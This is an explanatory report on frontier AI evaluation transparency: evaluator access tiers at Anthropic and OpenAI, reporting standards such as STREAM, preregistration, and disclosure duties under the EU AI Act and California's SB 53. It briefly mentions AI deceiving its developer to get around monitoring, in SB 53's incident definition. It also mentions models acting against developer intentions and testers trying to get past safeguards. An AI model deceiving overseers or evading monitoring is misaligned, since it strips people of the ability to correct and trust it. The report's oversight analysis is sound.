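In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this kind of access. According to NDTV, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
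| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted content. These terms are close to what Charnock and colleagues recommended.

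SecureBio, a reviewer in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has a good security reason to check a text on this subject before publication. But ordinary readers can verify very little about the subject themselves, so this is where they most need a reviewer who can publish freely. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

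The evaluators also differ in how they are paid. Anthropic says in its announcement that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against other significant commercial ties of this kind. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has an interest in keeping a client and partner happy.

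On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

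## What do reporting standards ask for, and would they reveal a failed method?

Agreements between developers and outside assessors settle who may publish and who may redact, but not what a report should contain. Several groups have written standards for a report's contents, most of which build on *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). In that paper, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model, covering the model's intended uses, how well it works for different groups of people, and any caveats.

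That format suited models with a single job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvalCards* that it suits today's general-purpose models less well. It has no instruction to link each claimed ability to the benchmark, prompt and scoring rule behind it, and no dedicated place for safety evaluations. A developer could fill in every heading without giving readers enough information to judge a test of a model's dangerous knowledge.

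### Four proposals from researchers

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed of the newer proposals. Version 1, still current in October 2025, covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It has two levels of credit for each entry.

| Part of the report | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The attacker and the ability in question; whether a score could be strong evidence either way; one sample question and answer | Score ranges and what they mean; whether the developer set them before the test |
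| Questions and grading | Number and format of questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers | Checks on the key; agreement between graders |
| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompting and tools | Limits on computing; sample prompts; efforts to get past safeguards |
| Model's performance | Main scores with their uncertainty; results under other test conditions, or a statement that there were none | Number of runs; reason for the choice of statistic |
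| Baseline | Number, qualifications and scores of the people tested; their time and resources | How the developer recruited and motivated them |
| Interpretation | The conclusion; results that would have changed it; a forecast for the next three to six months; time for staff to consider the results; any notable disagreement | Whether the developer preregistered its interpretation; how it handled disagreements |

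The developer is meant to fill in a three-page template, with outside evaluators writing the parts they know best, such as how they built the test. Other outsiders can then grade the report. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion. The three system cards in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* fell well short of that.

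Audit Cards, proposed by Staufer and colleagues, is for anyone who carries out an evaluation, inside or outside the company. It covers any kind of test but gives less detail on reporting scores. It asks evaluators to describe themselves, what they tested and how, their access and resources, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They should also give their reasons, assumptions and limitations for all of this. They can put the information in a system card instead of a separate document.

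An audit card should also state when its findings will expire, for example after substantial further training, and whether anyone will repeat the tests. That would help a reader who finds a reassuring result for a model that the developer has since updated. Staufer and colleagues refer evaluators to the specialist literature for details of each method.

Dhar and colleagues' EvalCards are much shorter. The developer fills in a table with the types of input and output tested, the languages, and a score for each benchmark with its metric and prompting method. Separate sections cover safety tests and third-party risk assessments. The developer also names a team to answer challenges to its claims and publishes deadlines for responding.

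Dhar and colleagues filled in sample cards for existing models from public reports. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, lists 63 languages and a score of 84.8 on a mathematics test. Under safety evaluations and third-party assessments, every cell contains "N.A". Without fixed headings, a reader might never have noticed that safety results were missing. But "N.A" could mean either that nobody ran a safety test or that someone ran one and kept the result private.

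Evaluation Cards, by Ghosh and colleagues, is a separate project despite the similar name. Software fills in nearly all of each card from public databases. The only item requested from developers is whether a model or benchmark is still maintained.

Ghosh and colleagues chose this design because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. Their underlying framework, drawn from 52 papers, includes pilots, preregistration and changes made during a test. The public cards omit these details because developers seldom publish them, so software usually can't collect them. Ghosh and colleagues expect preregistration records and similar documents to fill the gap. Even for information that is more often public, the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the fields filled in.

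### Official guidance

The main American document is a draft from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March 2026, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version since. The practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes, so developers would be free to ignore even a final version.

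CAISI also has a template for evaluation reports. The Canadian AI Safety Institute links to it in the post that ISED published. The institute expects such templates to become more common, but warns that they must stay flexible because rigid rules could lead developers to game them or discourage new methods. The institute itself offers a list of principles instead of a template. It recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, and more disclosure for systems that could do more harm.

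The international network's guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) is more specific about elicitation, but it excludes the interpretation of results and red-team tests of safeguards. An evaluator would therefore need other guidance to explain why a score was reassuring or to report a jailbreak test. Many of its practices also apply to tests of AI agents, but it leaves problems specific to those tests, such as the design of scaffolding, to other documents.

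### One result, reported twice

A detailed standard can add information that readers need to interpret a result. Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 52% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and concludes that the model lacks expert-level skill. A reader can't tell from this whether 52% is low, or why the model didn't score higher.

Now suppose the developer reports the same test again with STREAM's entries.

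| Reader's doubt | New information | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model have guessed? | 120 questions with short written answers | Guessing is unlikely to explain the score |
| Was the answer key right? | Two virologists wrote it and two others checked it | Serious errors are less likely |
| Was the grader reliable? | A program graded the answers and agreed with two virologists on 91 of a random 100 | Mostly, though some grades may be wrong |
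| Did refusals lower the score? | The release version refused 18 questions; a version without safeguards refused none and scored 61% | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Was 61% a matter of luck? | Five runs, with a 95% interval of 52% to 70% | The true score could be several points higher or lower |
| Is 61% a low score? | 14 virologists averaged 58%, with an interval of 50% to 66% | No, the model did about as well as experts |
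| Did the developer choose its threshold afterwards? | Before testing, it told a government institute that only a score below 50% without safeguards would count against expert-level skill | No, and the model scored above that line |
| Could better elicitation have raised the score? | With a search tool and longer answers, the model scored 66% | Yes, and further work might raise it again |

The fuller report contradicts the developer's original conclusion. The 52% figure was accurate, but it measured the model's knowledge and its refusals together. Without safeguards, the model performed about as well as the experts and did not meet the developer's standard for reassurance.

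Even a report with every entry complete can't resolve some doubts, such as whether skill on written questions carries over to a real laboratory. STREAM does require the developer to point out a major limitation like this one.

The reader also would not learn about other tests. Suppose the developer had also spent a month on a study in which the model guided volunteers through a harmless laboratory procedure by video. The cameras failed in half the sessions, so the team abandoned the study, even though volunteers had done well in the other half. The developer could truthfully complete STREAM's entries for the virology benchmark without mentioning the video study.

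### Where would a failed method appear?

The table compares the main requirements of the four research proposals and the Canadian post.

| Item | STREAM | Audit Cards | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards | Canadian post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Yes, for each test | Yes | No separate field | Those of the benchmark | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Left to guidance on each method | No separate field | Differences between published scores | Yes |
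| Elicitation | Yes, in detail | Partly, through method, access and resources | Prompting method | Basic settings | Settings and prompts |
| Disagreement among reviewers | Yes | Reports of review, but not disagreement | No, but outsiders can challenge claims | Conflicting scores, not opinions | No |
| Tests run but not reported | Partly | No | No | Left to preregistration | No |
| Methods tried and dropped | No | No | No | Left to preregistration | No |

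None of the five standards requires a full list of unreported tests or abandoned methods. STREAM comes closest on unreported tests. A developer that tried a benchmark with different tools or safeguards must report those results too, partly to discourage selective reporting. It must also describe any other important evidence behind its conclusion. In McCaslin and colleagues' model answer, a fictional company discloses that it assessed 12 threat scenarios in private and can't publish the details.

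But that rule covers only evidence that the developer relied on. If the team set the video study aside, the developer could argue that the study played no part in the conclusion. The entry on disagreement might still reveal the study. If three of eight team members thought the good sessions were alarming enough to count, the developer would have to report at least that there was a notable disagreement, and would have to summarise it to get full credit.

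STREAM does cover some small failures within a test. A developer must explain how it handled ambiguous questions, such as by excluding those on which experts couldn't agree, and must report problems that arose while people took the test. These rules apply only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders often can't tell when a developer has ignored one, so breaking it may not lower the score. A rule about dropped tests would have the same weakness, because a grader who doesn't know about the video study can't mark the developer down for omitting it.

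Of the official rules, NAAIMES's deals most directly with abandoned work. It asks evaluators to record which elicitation settings they discarded and why. This record would reveal a prompt that the team tried and dropped, but not a whole test that it dropped.

### Registering tests in advance

A grader could find a missing test by comparing the system card with a preregistered list of tests. To preregister a test, the evaluators record the plan and the rule for interpreting the outcome before seeing any results, then publish the record or deposit it with someone they can't pressure to change it. For an AI test, the plan should include the model version, the questions, the effort allowed for elicitation, the score that would change the developer's decision, and the conditions under which the team would abandon the test.

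STREAM includes part of this. In its example answer, a fictional developer gives the British and American government institutes its rule for raising a model's risk level. At least three of five conditions must hold. The five include the model beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks and raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. An institute with this rule would expect a result for each condition, so it would notice if the study of novices were left out.

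McCaslin and colleagues let a developer change its interpretation later if it discloses the change. But they grade a developer only on stating whether it preregistered. Read literally, this would let a developer that did not preregister get full credit by saying so.

A register of planned tests would go further by showing which tests a developer left out of its report. Suppose a developer registers 12 tests in March and reports nine in its June system card. The simulation for one missing test kept crashing, another test became too easy, and the third produced an alarming score. Readers who saw only the card would find nine sound tests, but the register would let them see that three were missing and ask why, which the developer could explain in a few lines.

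A register also makes staying silent riskier than in Dye's model, because readers know the developer planned the test. They have good reason to be suspicious if the result is missing, unless the developer can show that the test broke down.

The register would have to prevent tricks such as registering a test after seeing its score, which a developer could easily do because benchmarks are so quick to run. To rule this out, developers could register tests before the final version of the model exists, or an outside evaluator could run the decisive tests or inspect the logs.

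A developer could also register 12 tests and run 20. Readers wouldn't know about the other eight unless the developer reported them. But if readers gave little weight to good results from unregistered tests, the developer would gain less by running extra tests and reporting only the best results.

Researchers often find dangers through unplanned tests, so a register should allow these and only require researchers to label the results as exploratory. A team could register one benchmark with a limit of, say, 50 prompts and report how many it used, instead of registering each prompt separately. For a sensitive biological test, the public entry could give only the subject and date, and a government institute could hold the full plan.

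Studies with people can already use registers from other fields. McCaslin and colleagues recommend several for uplift studies, including the American Economic Association's register of randomised trials. Evaluators could use a similar format for benchmarks, but they would need to add rules about model versions and repeated runs, which those registers were not designed to cover.

### What happened in medicine and psychology

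*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) compares medical trials from before and after 2000, when the American public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened. It covers 55 large trials that tested drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

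| Date of publication | Trials | Significant benefit on the main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

The researchers had registered all 25 later trials. In 12 of them, they found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If they had been able to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, roughly half of the trials could have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate. This suggests how registration might have reduced the number of positive results, but it doesn't prove that anyone switched outcomes in the earlier trials.

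Other changes coincided with registration, so comparing trials from before and after it can't isolate its effect. Ordinary heart treatment had improved by 2000, which left less room for a new drug to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry funding was unrelated to success.

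A registered report is an article that a journal reviews and provisionally accepts before the researchers collect their data, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles from roughly the same period, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

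The researchers chose which format to use, which may explain some of the difference, since someone with a risky idea has more reason to want a promise of publication. Replication can't account for most of the gap, although many of the registered reports repeated earlier experiments, perhaps because someone doubted the original findings. Half of the 30 registered reports that were not replications supported the hypothesis, compared with 39% of the 41 replications.

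A registered report also combines a recorded plan with guaranteed publication, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The guarantee may matter more for AI developers, because a developer that preregisters privately can still withhold the result. If it has promised to publish every outcome, withholding one would break that promise.

I think these studies make a good case for trying a register of AI tests, but we can't predict from them how much it would change system cards. A proper trial would assign some evaluation teams to preregister and others to work as usual, then compare both sets of reports with the teams' logs.

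### Stock phrases, delays and low take-up

Checklists may lead developers to write stock phrases. Most of the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored mentioned limitations, but often only in general terms, which gives this worry some support. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking who wrote the test questions and whether anyone checked the answers independently, instead of asking vaguely how the developer made the test. They also had five people use a late draft of the checklist to score two real system cards, and clarified the wording in response.

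Specific numbers are harder to reuse than general statements. A developer can copy "our tests may not capture every risk" from one card to the next, but "the model refused 18 of 120 questions" will probably be false for the next model. Some STREAM entries are still easy to copy. For example, if nobody disagreed about the results, the developer gets full credit for saying so and describing how it would have handled a disagreement, and it could reuse that text unchanged for years.

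Another objection is that paperwork slows urgent safety work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote answers to their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. This is useful evidence about the length of a report, but the tests they described were imaginary, and they had every fact at hand. Nobody seems to have timed a company's staff completing the template. Staff who kept good records can look up the number of refusals in minutes, but others may have to run the test again.

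A short testing period doesn't rule out a detailed report. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days and still published its tasks, tools and scoring rules. Preregistration takes time before the test, but a team that plans to base a release decision on the result needs to settle its decision rule anyway. In an emergency, such as an attack in progress, evaluators should act first and write the full report afterwards.

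The best-supported objection to reporting standards is that few developers adopt them. Ghosh and colleagues propose automating the work, which makes adoption easier but can't reveal a test that the developer never published. Researchers have scored system cards against STREAM, but all of those cards came out before the standard, so we can't tell from the scores whether developers now follow it.

Machine-learning conferences widely use checklists on which authors describe their data, code and experiments. McCaslin and colleagues single out one introduced at NeurIPS in 2019 as perhaps the most successful. A conference can make its checklist a condition of submission, but a company that publishes a system card on its own website doesn't have to follow a standard unless a law or a major customer requires one. Outside evaluators can also adopt a standard voluntarily, as SecureBio does. It applies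 AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to every model assessment it conducts and adds practices of its own.

### OpenAI's card for an image classifier

Developers sometimes publish unflattering details without such pressure. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a tool that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, to help human reviewers decide which images to check first. Its card breaks down the results by estimated age, race and sex, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards in 2019.

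Mitchell is one of five experts who reviewed the card for Tech Policy Press. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the tool's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

A single overall score could have hidden this gap. If a tenth of the test images were tagged as Black and the tool caught 88% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 85%. With the breakdown, an organisation using the tool can lower the score at which it sends an image to a human reviewer, and researchers know which problem to work on.

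Rodriguez and colleagues see fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle to this kind of openness. OpenAI had reason to fear both, since eight US states had sued it the month before over alleged harm to users, including teenagers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). One card isn't enough to show that companies in general would take the same risk, especially since OpenAI gives this tool free to vetted organisations and had no sales to lose.

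Readers also can't tell how the tool compares with its rivals, because the makers of other classifiers don't publish comparable figures. Most outsiders can't repeat the test, since possessing the images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI used data from past cases through a partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The racial tags are estimates based on American categories, which, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, do not measure physical appearance. The gap would also differ in practice if the test images weren't typical.

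OpenAI's headline figures for the tool came from its own early tests. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that the tool could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones as OpenAI's existing system, and that the images it flagged were about twice as likely to show abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because if the tool finds the same number of abusive images among 52 flagged images instead of 100, each flagged image is 1.9 times as likely to be abusive.

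El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the tool's alerts as new abuse material in a test on images from real use. An organisation can tell from that figure how much of its reviewers' time would go on false alarms, but not how many abusive images the tool missed.

All of these results are for the version that OpenAI released, so a reader can't tell from them whether an earlier version had a smaller racial gap and OpenAI dropped it for some other reason.

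## What does the law require developers to disclose?

The European Union and several US states now require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to disclose some information about their safety evaluations. OpenAI published the racial breakdown for its image classifier voluntarily.

In the earlier example, a developer ran 12 tests on a new model and reported nine. Suppose the three missing tests were a simulated company network that kept crashing, a hacking quiz that every recent model passed, and a volunteer study that the team abandoned because of faulty cameras, despite alarming results. Which of the three could the developer leave out under each of these laws?

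### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

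For models with systemic risk, Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include a detailed description of the developer's evaluation strategies and their results. The strategies must include "the methodology on the identification of limitations". Read literally, this requires a developer to explain how it looks for limitations, but not to list the ones it found. A developer could describe its procedure for checking answer keys without mentioning that one key turned out to be wrong.

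The European Commission (2025) published more specific requirements in the Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in summer 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

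Signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. The report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and explain how the developer ran and scored each test and elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare the scores with human baselines, where these apply, and across versions of the model. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. None of the three system cards that Reed and his co-authors examined in 2025 included an example question.

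The developer in the example would have to include the volunteer study, since it could hardly argue that an alarming result was irrelevant. The developer might argue that the quiz was irrelevant because every model passes it. The crashed simulation produced no result, so it could probably be left out.

But the AI Office can ask for more. Under Measure 10.1 of the chapter, signatories must keep a detailed description of "the model evaluations conducted pursuant to this Chapter", including their results, for at least ten years after release. According to the Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), this measure covers the extra documentation that Annex XI requires for models with systemic risk. The measure isn't limited to relevant results, and a team that spent three weeks running a simulation has arguably conducted an evaluation even if the simulation crashed. The developer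 might reply that the simulation was only a pilot and so not "pursuant to this Chapter". Signatories must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment, which could include a decision to abandon a test. The AI Office could therefore learn about all three tests, but only if it asked.

The Code also covers tests later found to be faulty. A developer must update its Model Report if new developments seriously undermine its case that the model's risks are acceptable, for example by showing that a test poorly predicted behaviour in real use. For its most capable models, the developer must normally send an update at least every six months, listing what changed and why. A developer that had relied on SWE-bench Verified to show that a model was weak at programming would have had to consider an update after OpenAI's audit.

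### What the European public sees

The public gets much less than the AI Office.

| | AI Office, at release | AI Office, on request | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | All relevant results, with methods and samples | Detailed description of the evaluations conducted | High-level description of the risk assessment's results |
| What the developer may remove | Only what national security law requires | No specific right to redact | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
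| When the duty applies | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith | Whenever the AI Office asks | Only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk |

A developer could meet the public requirement without mentioning any of the three tests. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

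Outside evaluators could fill some of the gap. Signatories must normally give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of a released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. If these evaluators had more success with their own simulated network, readers could learn what the developer's test failed to measure.

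The rule is weaker for outside evaluators who help with the developer's own assessment. The Model Report sent to the AI Office must include their reports only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, so a contract could keep an evaluator's report on a failed test out of it.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and order a model off the market. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

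The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

A developer can be fined for answering a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The word "incomplete" matters most for abandoned tests. If the AI Office asked for every evaluation and the developer listed nine of the 12 it had run, the answer would be incomplete even if everything in it were true.

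The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or formal order against a developer under these powers by December 2026. The powers had been in force for only four months, and outsiders can't see most of what the AI Office receives, so the lack of public action doesn't show that every Model Report was complete.

### California's summaries

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to tell the public more than the EU's rules do. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must all publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, but the basic version contains only facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

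Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add "summaries" of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. They can put all of this in a system card. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

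The word "summaries" leaves a developer a lot of freedom. The law also covers only assessments conducted "pursuant to" the developer's own safety framework, so a pilot study outside the framework may not count. In the example, the developer could almost certainly omit the crashed simulation and probably the quiz. The volunteer study would be riskier to omit because the law also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it.

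If the developer wrote that none of its tests had caused concern, the statement would be false. If it wrote only that the model had stayed below the danger threshold on nine tests, the statement would be true, but a court would have to decide whether it implied that there were no other tests. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in a case about investors, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), holding that silence alone does not violate a federal ban on misleading statements but that a half-truth can. California's courts don't have to interpret SB 53 the same way, but the reasoning would help a developer that had said nothing about a test.

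Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is stricter than METR's agreements with developers, under which many redactions went unmarked. But the rule applies only to material removed from a document, so a developer that never mentions the volunteer study does not have to explain the omission.

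California receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. However, the definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

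Information may also come from employees. A developer can't punish staff who work on these risks for telling the Attorney General about a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. This would protect an engineer with good reason to think the volunteer study revealed such a danger, but probably not one who knew only that the simulation had crashed.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The penalty clause names only large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, compared with the EU's 3%. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles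 for governing AI and finds only partial or vague alignment.

### New York, Illinois and two California bills

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record the tests behind their safety assessments in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments, and the final law largely follows California's approach of having developers publish frameworks and summaries. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

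A developer could therefore probably leave the same tests out of its report in New York as in California. Even the earlier version might not have covered the crashed simulation, because the developer did not use that simulation in an assessment. But the detailed records would have helped an investigator find out how the developer reached its conclusion.

Starting in 2028, Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit ..." with the law's requirements (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). The developers must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards.

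An auditor with access to the developer's logs might notice that the developer ran 12 tests and reported nine. But the audit assesses compliance, so the auditor would have to decide whether omitting the other three broke a rule. If the framework promised a study with volunteers and its result was missing, the auditor would have good reason to ask questions. But if the framework promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor could find that the developer had complied.

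Two California bills from 2025 concern outside evaluators of AI. SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection against injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The bills might have made outside checks more common or more reliable, but neither, in its original form, would have required developers to publish abandoned tests.

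### An allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the framework's High level for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's intentions.

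OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and interpreted it as requiring these safeguards only if a model with High cybersecurity abilities could also work by itself for long periods, which OpenAI did not believe this model could do.

As of December 2026, the Attorney General does not appear to have brought any public case under SB 53, including over this release, so no court has decided who was right. The dispute does show that public complaints are likely to begin with a comparison of published documents. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its system card because OpenAI had disclosed the High rating. If a developer abandons a test and leaves it out of both documents, outsiders have nothing to compare.

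### Does liability encourage vague reports?

Critics of penalties for false statements argue that the penalties encourage developers to write less. Suppose a system card contains 20 specific claims about the developer's tests, each with a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A lawyer could remove most of that risk by replacing the 20 claims with "we conducted a range of evaluations".

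The same argument applies to safety frameworks, because SB 53 also penalises large developers for failing to follow their own. If a company promises to publish every result within 30 days, missing that deadline breaks the promise, but a promise to publish results "as appropriate" is so vague that a breach can hardly ever be shown.

California's legislators partly solved this problem. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they amended the bill to exempt statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. An honest mistake in one of the 20 claims would therefore usually be lawful. But the developer might still have to prove its good faith in an investigation, and a vague sentence would be easier to defend.

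The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence of how large the effect is for AI. Most frameworks contained vague promises before SB 53 took effect, so developers must have had other reasons for making them.

One possible answer is to protect people who report problems. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if they report it to NASA within ten days, unless they committed a crime or caused an accident. A similar system for AI could protect a developer that promptly told a government institute about a broken answer key or a failed safeguard. The institute could then warn other developers without naming the company. But readers of the system card wouldn't learn about the problem unless the institute published it, and a developer could still choose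 not to report.

Another answer is to require specific details, so that a vague report is itself a violation. The Code does this by requiring five random samples from each evaluation, which a statement like "We conducted a range of evaluations" can't satisfy. A rule for failed methods could require developers to list every test they started, with its purpose, its outcome and the reason for stopping. The list would need only one line for the crashed simulation.

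Medicine shows why such a rule also needs enforcement. US law requires researchers to post the results of many clinical trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year, and allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Researchers had posted results for 64% of them, including 41% on time, and the government had not fined anyone. As with the antidepressant trials, outsiders could count the missing results because there was an official record of the trials. A required list of AI tests would need a similar record to be checked against.

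The two answers work well together. The law could require a developer to list its tests but protect it from penalties if it found and corrected an honest mistake. The protection should not cover a developer that deliberately left a test off the list, since that would defeat the list's purpose.

### What developers promise voluntarily

Some voluntary promises go further than these laws. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to publish reports on significant new models, covering "the safety evaluations conducted" and significant limitations in performance. This wording is broader than California's "summaries" and, read strictly, could include the quiz and the volunteer study. But the companies could withhold dangerous-capability results if publishing them would be irresponsible, and the agreement had no penalties.

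At a summit in Seoul in 2024, more companies promised to be open about how they assess risks, except where the information would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking this promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google told *Time* that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by UK AISI. But the complaint was mainly about when Google made the results public.

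The companies also promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

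Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, which makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The scores measure what companies promise, not what they do, so a company could publish more or less than its framework requires.

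The promises about publishing results also differed. OpenAI's 2025 framework promised to publish "the scope of testing performed" for major releases, along with results for each category of risk it tracked. Anthropic promised "key information" about its evaluations, including summaries of its internal reports. In its framework, Google promised more narrowly that it would aim to inform governments if a model reached a danger threshold and posed a serious, unaddressed risk. In practice, Google also published model cards.

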